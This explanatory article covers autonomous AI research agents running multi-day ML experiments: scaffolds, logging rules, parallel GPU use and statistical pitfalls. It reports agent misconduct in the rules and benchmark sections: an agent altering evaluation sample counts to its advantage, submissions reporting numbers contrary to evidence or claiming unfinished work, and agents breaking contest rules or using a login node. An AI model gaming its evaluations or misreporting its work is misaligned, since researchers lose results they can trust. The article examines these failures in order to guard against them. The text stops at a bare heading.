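# Autonomous AI research agents in multi-day experiment sessions: what they do well, and how far their literature searches and novelty claims can be trusted

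## What is an autonomous research agent, and what happens in a multi-day session?

An autonomous research agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so it can plan experiments, write the code, run it and read the results without a person directing each step. Since early 2026, such agents have worked on machine-learning problems in sessions (continuous stretches of work on one research goal) that last from several hours to more than a week. They spend much of that time waiting for experiments to run. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) reproduces the screen of an agent 8 hours and 39 minutes into a session. Six training runs are in progress at once, and the agent has set timers for 45, 60 and 90 minutes to check on them. Until a timer goes off, training continues, but the language model generates no text and so costs nothing.

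When a run finishes, the agent reads the result, writes it down, decides what to try next and starts another. In one of the sessions Zimmer and colleagues describe, the agent worked this way for more than 20 hours and ran more than 40 experiments without human intervention.

### The parts of a session

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and estimating again. On its own it can only produce text, so other software executes the commands it writes and adds the output to what the model reads next. This software and the standing instructions that go with it are called the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are general-purpose scaffolds for programming, and many of the sessions in 2026 ran on one of them.

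A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session exceeds this limit, a shorter summary replaces the older text. This step, called compaction, loses detail, and Zimmer and colleagues warn that an agent may then retry an approach that has already failed. Their agents therefore keep a written record of every experiment outside the model.

The experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program, and the baseline is the existing method that a new one has to improve on. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seed give slightly different results, so a small gain over the baseline in a single run may be luck.

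For language models the usual yardstick is validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token in that text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so it expresses the same measure on another scale. Lower is better for both. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely tokens.

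The 3.28 figure comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has become popular for testing research agents. In the version agents mostly play, the task is to train a small language model of 124 million parameters to that loss in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training) and related settings. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, the baseline needs 3,290 steps. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times, on eight seeds it cannot change, with an average loss below 3.27859. The small margin under 3.28 is there so that luck alone would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts.

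### Five levels of involvement

Researchers use language models in many ways that involve no autonomy at all. Zimmer and colleagues distinguish five levels.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything, with ordinary software |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers questions about concepts, literature or a faulty proof | Asks, judges the answers, does the work |
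| 2 | Typist | Writes code or text but does not execute it | Decides, and reviews every output |
| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out one task: edits files, runs the code, fixes what fails | Checks the result and assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Runs one experiment after another under a research plan, for hours to days | Sets the direction, reads the reports, audits the results |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here because it changes who chooses the next experiment. A level 3 collaborator asked to add a new learning-rate schedule writes it, runs it, fixes it if necessary, and stops. A level 4 research associate receives a plan with goals, metrics, constraints and a list of what has already failed, then uses each result to choose the next experiment without waiting for a reply. Multi-day sessions belong to level 4, which is the focus of the rest of this discussion.

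Agents described as "autonomous" still get some human supervision. Zimmer and colleagues include periodic human review in level 4 and warn that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers two weeks of agent work in which staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly just to check what an agent was doing. At other times, an agent had broken the contest's rules, fixated on a single method or needed a restart.

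### From The AI Scientist to sessions of days and weeks

Attempts to automate research go back at least to the 1970s, with programs such as the Automated Mathematician. In machine learning, automation long meant searching for good settings or network designs among options that people had defined by hand. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole process from idea to finished paper. Their system started from a small working training script. A language model proposed ideas, scored them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and dropped any that looked too similar to papers it found through Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific literature. A coding assistant then planned and ran the experiments in at most five rounds, with up to four attempts to repair a crash. The system then wrote a paper, and a reviewer built on GPT-4o graded it. Each paper cost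 less than 15 dollars to produce. Lu and colleagues described the typical paper as interesting and of medium quality.

A later version did not need the starting script. In 2025 the team submitted three of its papers, with the organizers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and that the team withdrew it as planned. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the project, points out that the paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. This was a first, but a modest one, because people had picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions (the main conference took 32%), and the team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was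 good enough for the main conference.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March of that year, dropped the paper-writing altogether. It consists of three files that matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it during a session. The second holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may rewrite anything in it. The third contains the instructions, in plain language, and is the only one the human edits. The agent then repeats a short loop:

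1. Edit the training file.
2. Train for exactly five minutes.
3. Read the score, which is validation loss converted to bits per byte of text so that models with different vocabularies remain comparable.
4. Keep the edit if the score has improved, otherwise revert it, and start again.

This gives about twelve experiments an hour on one GPU, or about a hundred in a night. Because every experiment runs for the same fixed time, results on one machine are comparable whatever the agent has changed, but they do not carry over to a different machine. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports on a two-day session in which the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the improvements sped up its training by 11%.

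Some critics replied that Karpathy had reinvented part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large laboratories have used for years. He answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet. The critics are right that the loop is old, but AutoML mostly chooses the next change through random variation or evolutionary algorithms, whereas an agent can start from a hypothesis or a paper it has read. This also makes novelty harder to judge, because an idea from a session may already have appeared in a paper the agent read.

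Sessions then quickly grew longer. Zimmer and colleagues cite usage data for Claude Code in which the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted stretches of work rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Their own session, from around March, ran for more than twenty hours. In the two weeks before mid-May, Prime Intellect had Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) carry out about 10,000 runs on the nanoGPT speedrun. By August the company had compared 18 models in 153 sessions, each with eight GPUs, the longest lasting about eight days. The same month, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported on agents given six days for a different kind of task, a research question with no score to optimize.

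Not all builders of these systems think more autonomy is the way forward. In October, *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presented the successor to The AI Scientist. The new system can run by itself or alongside a human researcher. The paper's reason for including a human is that fully autonomous agents draw on a narrow range of ideas and short-sightedly pursue the nearest improvement.

### Correct, new and better

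At the end of a session, the agent delivers its results, usually with a written report. The report may include claims that a result is correct, that the idea behind it is new, or that the method outperforms other methods. Each of these claims needs different evidence, though people easily confuse them.

A result is correct if the code does what the report describes, the numbers come from the runs, and the effect persists when the random seed changes. Anyone with the session's files and enough computing power can check all of this. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, graded 135 submissions by nine agents, including ones built on Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and most failed its integrity checks. In 90 submissions the paper and the code did not match, in 85 a reported number contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. In a separate assessment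 of literature and originality, 63 of the 135 fell short.

Whether an idea is new depends on prior art, meaning everything relevant that is already public. Experiments can't settle this because the evidence lies outside the session, and one overlooked paper is enough to overturn a claim of novelty.

Showing that a method is better than its rivals takes both a search for the rival methods and experiments that compare them under equal conditions. Beating the baseline is not enough. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, the best agent, using the model Fable 5, cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726. This gain was large and carefully tested, but the human record at the time was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up how people had reached it.

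Zimmer and colleagues describe a twenty-hour session in which an agent had to improve Muon, a recent optimizer. Its best variant lowered perplexity by about 5%. The gain held up across random seeds, which is good evidence that it is real in the setting tested. The agent's literature search found three recent papers with closely related modifications of Muon, and the agent implemented two of them and compared them with its own. Zimmer and colleagues decline to call the method new because they cannot rule out that someone has published the same combination. They also decline to call it better than the competing methods because the experiments covered only one architecture and one dataset.

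A method can also pass one of these tests and fail another. In Prime Intellect's spring sessions, Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990, mainly by tuning and combining techniques that other contestants had already made public. When the staff required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents proposed many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. Experts who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues gave one paper 3 out of 4 for originality, 2 out of 4 for quality and a clear rejection overall.

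A single verdict on a whole paper hides such differences. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system with verified code, novel hypotheses and results that consistently outperform the best human-made models, and uses ratings from automated reviewers to support the quality of the system's papers. Such ratings cannot replace rerunning the code, searching the literature or making a fair comparison with rivals. Human peer review has a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a reviewer with a few hours can establish whether an agent's finding is "correct, novel, and useful". They cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

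## How does an agent plan a long session and keep track of it?

An agent needs a record of what it has done because several days of experiments do not fit into its context window. Anyone who wants to check its claims after the session needs the same record. Long sessions therefore depend largely on a few text files and rules about what goes into them. The framework of Zimmer and colleagues is a well-documented example. In it, a general-purpose scaffold such as Claude Code reads a file of instructions and then works inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer from which it should not be able to damage anything else.

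### Setting up a project

For a new project, the researcher provides the question, including hypotheses and criteria for judging the results, and the software, data and GPUs needed to investigate it. The researcher also provides any existing knowledge, which can be code, notes with derivations, references or a list of approaches that failed. Zimmer and colleagues found working code and a write-up of earlier attempts especially useful.

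The agent then asks about whatever is still unclear. Zimmer and colleagues provide a setup command for this dialogue, which covers the goal, the metrics, the constraints and the computing budget. Afterwards the agent reads the project's files and writes what it has learned into an instruction file, which it rereads at the start of every session. This file already contains rules that apply to every project. In one public version, *Research Agent Instructions*, the project part has entries for the main metric, the exact command that computes it, the baseline's score, the settings that must stay fixed, the files the agent must not touch, and the minimum decision scale, meaning the smallest model or problem size at which a result counts as evidence.

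Finally, the agent drafts a plan and creates two more files: a report that will hold every experiment and derivation, and a to-do list for open questions, unverified claims and postponed work. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent starts and needs a person again only if something unexpected happens or the plan has to change.

### The experiment loop

Each experiment then follows eight steps:

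1. Explore the existing code and write down how it works.
2. Plan the experiment in the report before writing any code, starting with cheap ideas.
3. Implement the smallest change that tests the idea.
4. Evaluate it, first with quick checks and then with the full measurement.
5. Analyse the result and give a hypothesis for why the change helped or failed.
6. Record everything in the report.
7. Commit the change, which means saving the state of the code in Git, a program that keeps every saved version. The message attached to it gives the experiment's number, a short description and the score.
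8. Iterate, building on what worked. *Research Agent Instructions* adds that after three failed variations of one idea the agent should move on.

Every experiment gets its own entry in the report, with seven required fields.

| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | The problem the experiment addresses |
| Hypothesis | Why the approach should work |
| Method | The mathematics, in proper notation |
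| Implementation | The files and lines it changed |
| Results | A table with the method, the model or problem instance, the metric and the difference |
| Analysis | Why it worked or did not, and what that reveals |
| Next steps | What to try in light of the result |

The agent writes the plan before the code, so a reader can compare what it expected with what it found. This only works if the agent leaves the earlier text alone, and it can rewrite that text because the report is its own. Google Labs' *momoa researcher* prevents this with a research log that lets the agent add entries but not change them. With an ordinary report, an auditor would have to compare the versions saved in Git to detect changes.

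### The rules and the failures behind them

Zimmer and colleagues call their ten general rules commandments. They wrote each one in response to a failure they had seen, and each is specific enough to check. For example, anyone can see from the report whether an experiment changed one thing or two.

One rule is to change exactly one thing per experiment. After a success, the agent tended to combine its next idea with the last one in the same experiment, which made it impossible to tell which had helped. In the Muon session, for example, the 5% drop in perplexity came from two changes. A normalization step lowered it by about 3% on its own, and weight decay lowered it by about 2%. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks the network's weights slightly throughout training, and the benchmark's version of Muon lacked it. If the agent had added both changes at once, the report could easily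 have credited the whole 5% to the normalization.

Evaluation has three tiers. The first takes seconds and shows only whether the code runs. The second takes minutes and checks for any effect on a small subset. The third is the full evaluation, and only its results are reported. With these tiers, the agent doesn't have to run a full evaluation after every edit. They are also meant to stop it from dropping an idea because of a poor result on a toy model. In a project on pruning, which sets many of a language model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run, several extensions of the agent's method did not help small models but brought improvements of 7–11% on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

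Even a full evaluation can mislead if it covers only one model. Another agent studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and tested whether the order in which the algorithm processes the weights matters. A better order lowered perplexity by 20% on one Qwen model and by 74% on Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B.

Agents also reported small gains as successes without asking how large a gain was possible. Zimmer and colleagues therefore require a theoretical best case before the agent writes a heuristic, a quick method with no guarantee of finding the best answer. In the pruning project, the agent wanted to adjust the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. It first used least squares, the standard method for minimizing squared error, to find out how much such an adjustment could achieve. Let E₀ be the error without any adjustment, E₁ the error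 with the heuristic and E* the error with the least-squares solution. The heuristic's share of the possible improvement is then

(E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − E*)

For the agent's correction, which takes ten lines of code, this share was 92%. There was little reason to look for something more elaborate.

When a run crashed, agents tended to conclude that the idea was bad. One agent ran out of GPU memory and decided that its method "doesn't scale". In fact, the code was storing a large matrix unnecessarily, and after the agent fixed this, the method improved significantly on the baseline. Under the rule, a crash is a bug, and the agent has to investigate it, fix it and run the experiment again. An agent should also suspect a bug when a score is terrible. In the quantization project, one variant's perplexity fell from 437 to 9.22 after the agent found an error in how the code computed scaling factors.

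The agent also must not change the evaluation metric, the test data, the fixed settings or the definition of the problem, and it may not pick favourable seeds. Zimmer and colleagues had seen an agent change the number of evaluation samples to save time. The new number happened to give better scores, so the agent's method gained an unfair advantage over the baselines.

The agent records everything in the report, including failures. Before this rule existed, agents kept results only in the context window and lost them at the next compaction. The rule is worded strictly ("if it is not in the report, it did not happen") because agents also sometimes believe they have a result that they never recorded. In the quantization project, 9 of the 24 experiments had negative results, and Zimmer and colleagues considered these more informative than the positive ones.

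Some of the other rules concern working habits. Agents kept stopping to ask whether to continue, even with many tasks left. They also skipped ideas as too slow to implement, although they typically wrote the code in less than a minute. The instructions now tell them to finish everything that doesn't need a human decision before reporting. Further rules require one experiment per GPU and forbid citing papers from memory.

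It is hard to say how much these rules contribute, because Zimmer and colleagues report no systematic comparison of the same projects with and without them. They added an instruction each time they saw an agent fail, and they report improvements afterwards. Agents can also ignore instructions in a text file, as they did in the six-day runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where they also left budgets unused. Enforcing a rule with a program is safer where possible, and the framework allows this through automatic checks that start after an edit or a run.

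### When the context window fills up

Compaction can make an agent lose important observations as well as its memory of failed approaches. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) name inadequate context management as one of two fundamental limitations of existing research agents, and they build automatic compaction into their own system, freephdlabor. Zimmer and colleagues tried autonomous compaction and found no positive impact. They recommend that the researcher trigger compaction by hand, and they describe the problem as unsolved.

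Their main remedy is to keep as little as possible in the context window. A training program can print thousands of lines, so the agent sends this output to a log file and reads only the last few lines, unless something looks wrong. It writes whatever it has to remember in the report and the to-do list.

After a compaction, or at the start of a new session, the agent reads these two files along with the project instructions and the most recent entries in the Git log. *Research Agent Instructions* then has it summarize the best result so far, the last experiment and the next step before it continues. The Git log messages contain the scores, so twenty lines are enough to show what the agent has tried lately and how well it worked. The agent cannot recover observations it did not write down.

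A complete record grows with every experiment, and the agent has to reread it each time. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) instead caps the agent's memory at about 5,000 characters, however long it has been running. Up to 3,000 of these are for a project description that the agent cannot change, and the rest are for a log of key results and recent decisions. The conversation with the model starts afresh after every experiment cycle. In one deployment, the log contained 1,978 characters after 30 days and 120 cycles.

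Zhang argues that this keeps the most valuable information, much as a human researcher remembers milestones and forgets routine. However, when the list of results gets too long, the oldest entry is deleted even if it is important, and only the last 15 decisions are kept. At Zhang's rate of two to four experiments a day, and assuming one decision per experiment, the agent keeps a record of its reasoning for about a week at most, so this memory would not stop it from repeating a failure from the previous month.

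### Waiting without calling the model

Zhang estimates that training takes up 90–99% of a typical experiment cycle. The language model has nothing useful to do during training, but a simple scaffold may still call it every few minutes to check whether the run has finished. Each call makes the model process its instructions and the conversation again, even if nothing has changed. Checking an eight-hour run every five minutes takes 96 calls. At about 2,000 tokens per call, that is 192,000 tokens, which costs roughly $0.50 at the prices of Claude Sonnet, the model Zhang used.

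Deep Researcher Agent uses an ordinary program to monitor training runs. Every 15 minutes, the program checks whether the training process still exists and whether the GPU is busy, and reads the last 50 lines of the log. It calls the model only when the process has ended. Because the model does not judge a run in progress, a run that has gone wrong without crashing may occupy its GPU until the end.

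Zhang reports an average language model cost of $0.08 a day, against more than $50 for an agent that keeps querying the model. The $50 looks like a monthly figure, because the paper's own cost table puts the conventional agent at $1.60 a day, or $48 over 30 days. The $0.08 is also low, because it covers planning and analysis but not writing and launching code, which the table puts at another $0.08. By these numbers the method is 10 to 20 times cheaper, rather than the roughly 600 times implied by the reported figures. That is still a large relative saving, although the conventional agent is also inexpensive.

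The system ran for more than 30 days on four projects and completed over 500 experiment cycles. Before each real run, it had to do a dry run, usually of two training steps, which exposed errors in 18% of the planned experiments. In the most successful project, the target metric improved by 52% over more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain in the first 50. Zhang stepped in with new directions every three to five days. The author reported all of these figures about their own projects, and the paper does not name the target metric.

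Agents can also crash or lose their connection during long training runs. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network's weights and the training state on separate servers, so an agent can fail and restart without interrupting a run that takes days.

### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave a single agent one design problem and followed its work for about ten weeks. They describe the model only as a frontier model with a command-line interface. The agent submitted about 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Excluding jobs that ended within five minutes, the median job ran for about 2.5 hours and the longest for about six days.

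The agent's task was to improve an unusual image classifier. In a standard vision transformer, a mechanism called attention relates different positions in the image to each other. In this classifier, attention had to relate channels, which are the features the network computes from the image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because most published recipes do not apply to it, so the agent could not just follow one.

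The two researchers divided the work into phases and decided when each began. The datasets are standard collections of labelled images with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Phase | Dataset | Numbered hypotheses | Accepted | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 36% | Issued the research brief and the working rules |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 38% | Added literature search and permitted changes to the code |
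| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 32 | 32% | Chose a harder dataset and allowed a larger network |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | 18 | 2 of 18 | Asked for bold structural ideas |

This agent ran one experiment at a time, unlike the agents of Zimmer and colleagues. Before each run, it recorded the motivation, the literature behind the idea, the exact change and the expected cost in a research log. It then submitted the job and stopped. A small script woke the agent when the job ended, and the agent added the result to the log and compared it with the best network so far, called the champion.

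Each phase had its own Git branch, a separate line of saved versions. If the new network beat the champion, the agent committed the change and the new network became the champion. If not, the agent reverted the code but left the hypothesis in the log, so anyone could see what it had tried and reconstruct it. Once the log became too long to use effectively, the agent also wrote a compact summary of what it had learned, and it read both the log and the summary at the start of each session. When the researchers briefly dropped the fixed template for log entries to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse.

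Progress was very uneven. The first hypothesis, which added a standard feedforward layer to the attention blocks, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 91.08%, about 80% of the agent's total gain on that dataset. (The network also grew from 1.7 million parameters to nearly 6 million over the first phase, so part of the overall gain may reflect its size.) The agent then briefly tuned the training settings, and five of seven changes helped a little. Progress then stalled, and the agent accepted only six of the next 29 hypotheses, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points.

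Some of these acceptances mean very little. One change became the new champion with a gain of 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct image out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment with other random seeds, so some changes were probably accepted by luck.

The agent did not recognize that it had exhausted the available options. It started making progress again when the researchers let it search the literature and change the code as well as the settings. The share of hypotheses that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy from 95.10% to 96.59%. The researchers also rewrote the brief at this point to encourage new mechanisms, so the improvement can't be attributed to the literature search alone.

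When the agent moved to CIFAR-100, it kept settings that no longer suited the task. Switching off mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but switching a mild version back on gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent retested such choices only after the researchers told it to. This illustrates why Zimmer and colleagues do not allow conclusions from small experiments, though the small experiments here were full evaluations.

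On ImageNet the agent found one notable improvement, from 77.65% to 77.91%. It then proposed five narrow variations of the same block, all of which failed. It repeatedly wrote in its log that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small modification. The sixth attempt was finally different but also failed, and the researchers ended the project.

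Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this caution mostly to their own workflow. An agent that always builds on the champion and keeps a change only when it beats the champion is doing greedy hill climbing, so it never accepts a worse result in order to reach a better one later. Testing one change at a time adds to the problem, because two changes that help only in combination will each fail separately. The workflow does not explain everything, however. After a bold idea had failed, the agent made cautious changes for several rounds even when it was allowed to be bold again, and its literature searches kept returning to the same well-known papers.

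Safdar and Saadeldin suggest requiring an entirely new mechanism every few experiments, keeping several champions in parallel, and noting the scale at which each finding holds so that the agent retests it when the scale changes. They have not tested these suggestions. Their evidence comes from one run of one agent on one problem, and they present their split between workflow and model as a hypothesis.

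The human contribution was small but not negligible. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, and during active phases they also spent one to two hours a day watching for malfunctions. Early on, for example, the agent twice tried to train a network on the cluster's login computer, until a script made this impossible. One intervention also supplied some of the research ideas. The brief for the last phase offered five example directions, and the agent ended up trying versions of all five. One of those directions led to its best ImageNet result, which used a low-rank form of attention adapted from a 2020 paper.

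## How do agents spread experiments over many GPUs, and what does that change?

An agent that runs one experiment at a time, as Safdar and Saadeldin's did, has to wait for each result before it can try the next idea. Preparing an experiment usually takes the language model a minute or less, so one agent can keep many GPUs busy. Running experiments in parallel shortens a session and lets the agent compare a dozen variants at once, whereas a sequential agent can only test one change against the current best. Comparing many variants also creates a statistical problem, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

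### Sending out the runs

Zimmer and colleagues have the agent check which GPUs are free before every batch of work by running nvidia-smi, a standard command that lists a computer's GPUs and their current load. Each experiment then gets its own GPU, and no GPU may stay idle while independent experiments are waiting.

Large clusters consist of many computers, called nodes, which several people share. A job scheduler such as Slurm decides which job runs on which node and queues the rest. Under the rules of Zimmer and colleagues, an agent with several nodes lists them at the start of the session and sends experiments to them, each in its own container. It may only send out experiments that are independent of each other. If experiment B builds on the change in experiment A, B has to wait, because A's change may not work.

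Simultaneous experiments also require separate copies of the code. Otherwise an agent could edit the training script for its next idea just before another run reads it, and that run would test the wrong version. Git's worktree feature gives each agent session its own folder of files, with one history shared among them.

Some agents handle parallel jobs badly. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from published machine-learning papers, includes a test in which an agent using GPT-5 could start jobs in the background and check on them later. In one task, the agent started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Over five tasks, it averaged 13% of the published results, compared with 39% for the ordinary version of the agent. The test was small, and GPT-5 has since had several successors.

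### Sixteen GPUs for eight hours

SkyPilot used its open-source tool, which launches jobs on clusters and clouds, to give Claude Code 16 GPUs for a night of Karpathy's autoresearch. Each run again lasted five minutes and was scored by validation bits per byte. The agent described each experiment in a short configuration file and started it in the background. It could also queue another experiment to start on the same GPU as soon as the current one ended.

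In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results. The others crashed or were still in the queue. The score fell from 1.003 to 0.974, an improvement of 2.9%. The session cost less than $300, including about $9 for the language model. SkyPilot divides the session into five phases, which the agent had not planned.

| Phase | Experiments (approx.) | What the agent varied | Score |
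|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | Batch size, weight decay, learning rates, depth | 1.003 → 0.981 |
| 2 | 200–420 | Width of the network | 0.981 → 0.977 |
| 3 | 420–560 | Training settings for the wider network | 0.977 → 0.975 |
| 4 | 560–700 | Settings of the Muon optimizer | 0.975 → 0.974 |
| 5 | 700–910 | Combinations of the remaining settings | Under 0.0001 per experiment |

SkyPilot considers phase 2 the best example of what parallel runs make possible. The agent tried six network widths in a single five-minute wave, saw the trend and chose one twice the original. An even wider network did worse because it completed too few training steps in five minutes. An agent running one experiment at a time would have needed half an hour and might have given up after the first disappointing width. Still, most of the total gain (0.022 of 0.029) came from phase 1, which was mostly ordinary tuning.

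The GPUs were far from fully used. At five minutes per run, 16 GPUs can complete at most 1,536 runs in eight hours. The 910 submitted experiments were 59% of that maximum, and the 700 valid ones were 46%. Some of this shortfall is hard to avoid, since setup and the agent's thinking add about a minute per experiment, which lowers the maximum to 1,280.

SkyPilot also reports that the agent reached its best score in 8 hours, nine times faster than the 72 hours simulated for a sequential agent. Running 700 experiments at ten an hour would take about 70 hours, so the simulation seems to assume that an agent with one GPU would run the same experiments. A real sequential agent would see each result before choosing the next experiment, and could skip some of them.

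### What a grid reveals

For much of the session, the agent ran experiments in waves of 10 to 13 at once. With that many GPUs, it can run a grid, testing every combination of the chosen values. For example, three weight decay values and four learning rates make 12 experiments, which all finish in one wave.

A grid can reveal that two changes help only in combination. Suppose an agent is considering a wider network and a lower learning rate, and the four possible runs would give these (invented) losses:

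| | Old learning rate | Lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| Wider network | 1.003 | 0.990 |

A sequential agent tries the lower learning rate, gets 1.002 and reverts it. It then tries the wider network, gets 1.003 and reverts that too. It never runs the combination, which scores 0.990, the best of the four. If the two effects added up, the combination would score 1.005. The difference between 1.005 and 0.990 is called the interaction, and measuring it takes all four runs.

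A grid also shows which change helped, as changing one thing per experiment is meant to do, because it includes runs with each change alone. When Zimmer and colleagues' agent ran a two-by-two grid on its optimizer changes, the combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains, so testing the changes separately had not missed a large interaction. But a full grid of five settings with three values each takes 243 runs, so the agent still has to decide which combinations are worth testing.

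An agent can avoid greedy search without extra GPUs by keeping several champions, as Safdar and Saadeldin suggested. In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on autoresearch. Their agent keeps a population of earlier versions, with the code changes, notes and scores for each, and can continue from any of them. With the same compute, all three variants of this method reached a lower loss than the original loop, which quickly settled on one local optimum.

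### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose an agent tests 13 changes that have no effect. Their scores will still differ because of the random seeds, and the agent will pick the best one. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of 13 runs will on average be about 1.7s better than the mean, and the best of 910 about 3.2s better. This apparent gain keeps growing with the number of runs, but slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of 1.03s for 4 candidates and 1.77s for 16.

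In practice some changes are better than others. Let d be the standard deviation of the real differences between candidates, and κ the factor from the previous paragraph (1.7 for 13 runs). If the noise in each run is independent, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is

κ · √(d² + s²)

and the share of this lead that is due to luck is

s² / (d² + s²)

If the real differences are as large as the noise, half of the lead disappears when someone repeats the run. If they are half as large as the noise, 80% disappears. Late gains therefore deserve more suspicion than early ones, because the remaining ideas hardly differ once the agent has found the big improvements.

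Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, estimated the noise on the autoresearch task by repeating five configurations with different seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.0007 bits per byte. At that noise level, luck alone would make the best of 13 runs look about 0.0012 better than average, and the best of 910 about 0.0022. The total gain of 0.029 in SkyPilot's session is much too large for luck to explain. But luck could explain the main discovery of phase 4, a new value for one optimizer setting that improved the result by about 0.001. The agent found it in a wave of runs on ten GPUs, and the best of ten identical runs would show about the same gain.

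Hu and Tang measured the effect in a different kind of loop, where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 items the loop never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instructions worse.

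The remedy is to measure the winner again and disregard the score that made it the winner. Prime Intellect uses eight fixed seeds for this. Gao and colleagues use a rule that needs fewer runs. Their system immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations. It repeats any smaller gain with a second seed, and both runs must beat the current champion. The rule is meant to prevent what they call champion pollution, where a change accepted by luck becomes the standard for every later comparison, but it only reduces the risk. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one run, so a change with no real effect will still pass the two-standard-deviation threshold about 8% of the time, assuming that the champion's own score was not a lucky one.

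### Faster GPUs get better scores

Scores from runs with a fixed time limit are not comparable across machines, and SkyPilot's agent used two kinds of GPU at once, 13 Nvidia H100s and 3 faster H200s. A training step took about 263 milliseconds on an H200 and about 283 on an H100, so the H200s completed around 8% more steps in five minutes. Identical configurations scored about 0.005 lower on the H200s, a difference roughly seven times the standard deviation that Gao and colleagues measured between seeds.

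Nobody had told the agent about this difference, but it noticed the pattern after a few waves and worked out the cause. From then on it screened ideas on the H100s and repeated the best two or three on the H200s, where some rankings changed. Letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak by the end of training sometimes beat 5% on an H100 but always lost on an H200, probably because the longer training run benefits from a higher rate near the end.

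The difference between GPUs also affects the reported progress. The score of 0.975 at the end of phase 3 comes from an H200, and SkyPilot does not say which type of GPU produced the 0.977 before it. If it was an H100, the better hardware could explain the entire improvement. An agent can avoid this problem by running the baseline and the new version on the same type of GPU. It can also limit the number of training steps instead of the time, but then the comparison doesn't account for methods that make each step slower.

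### Several agents sharing the work

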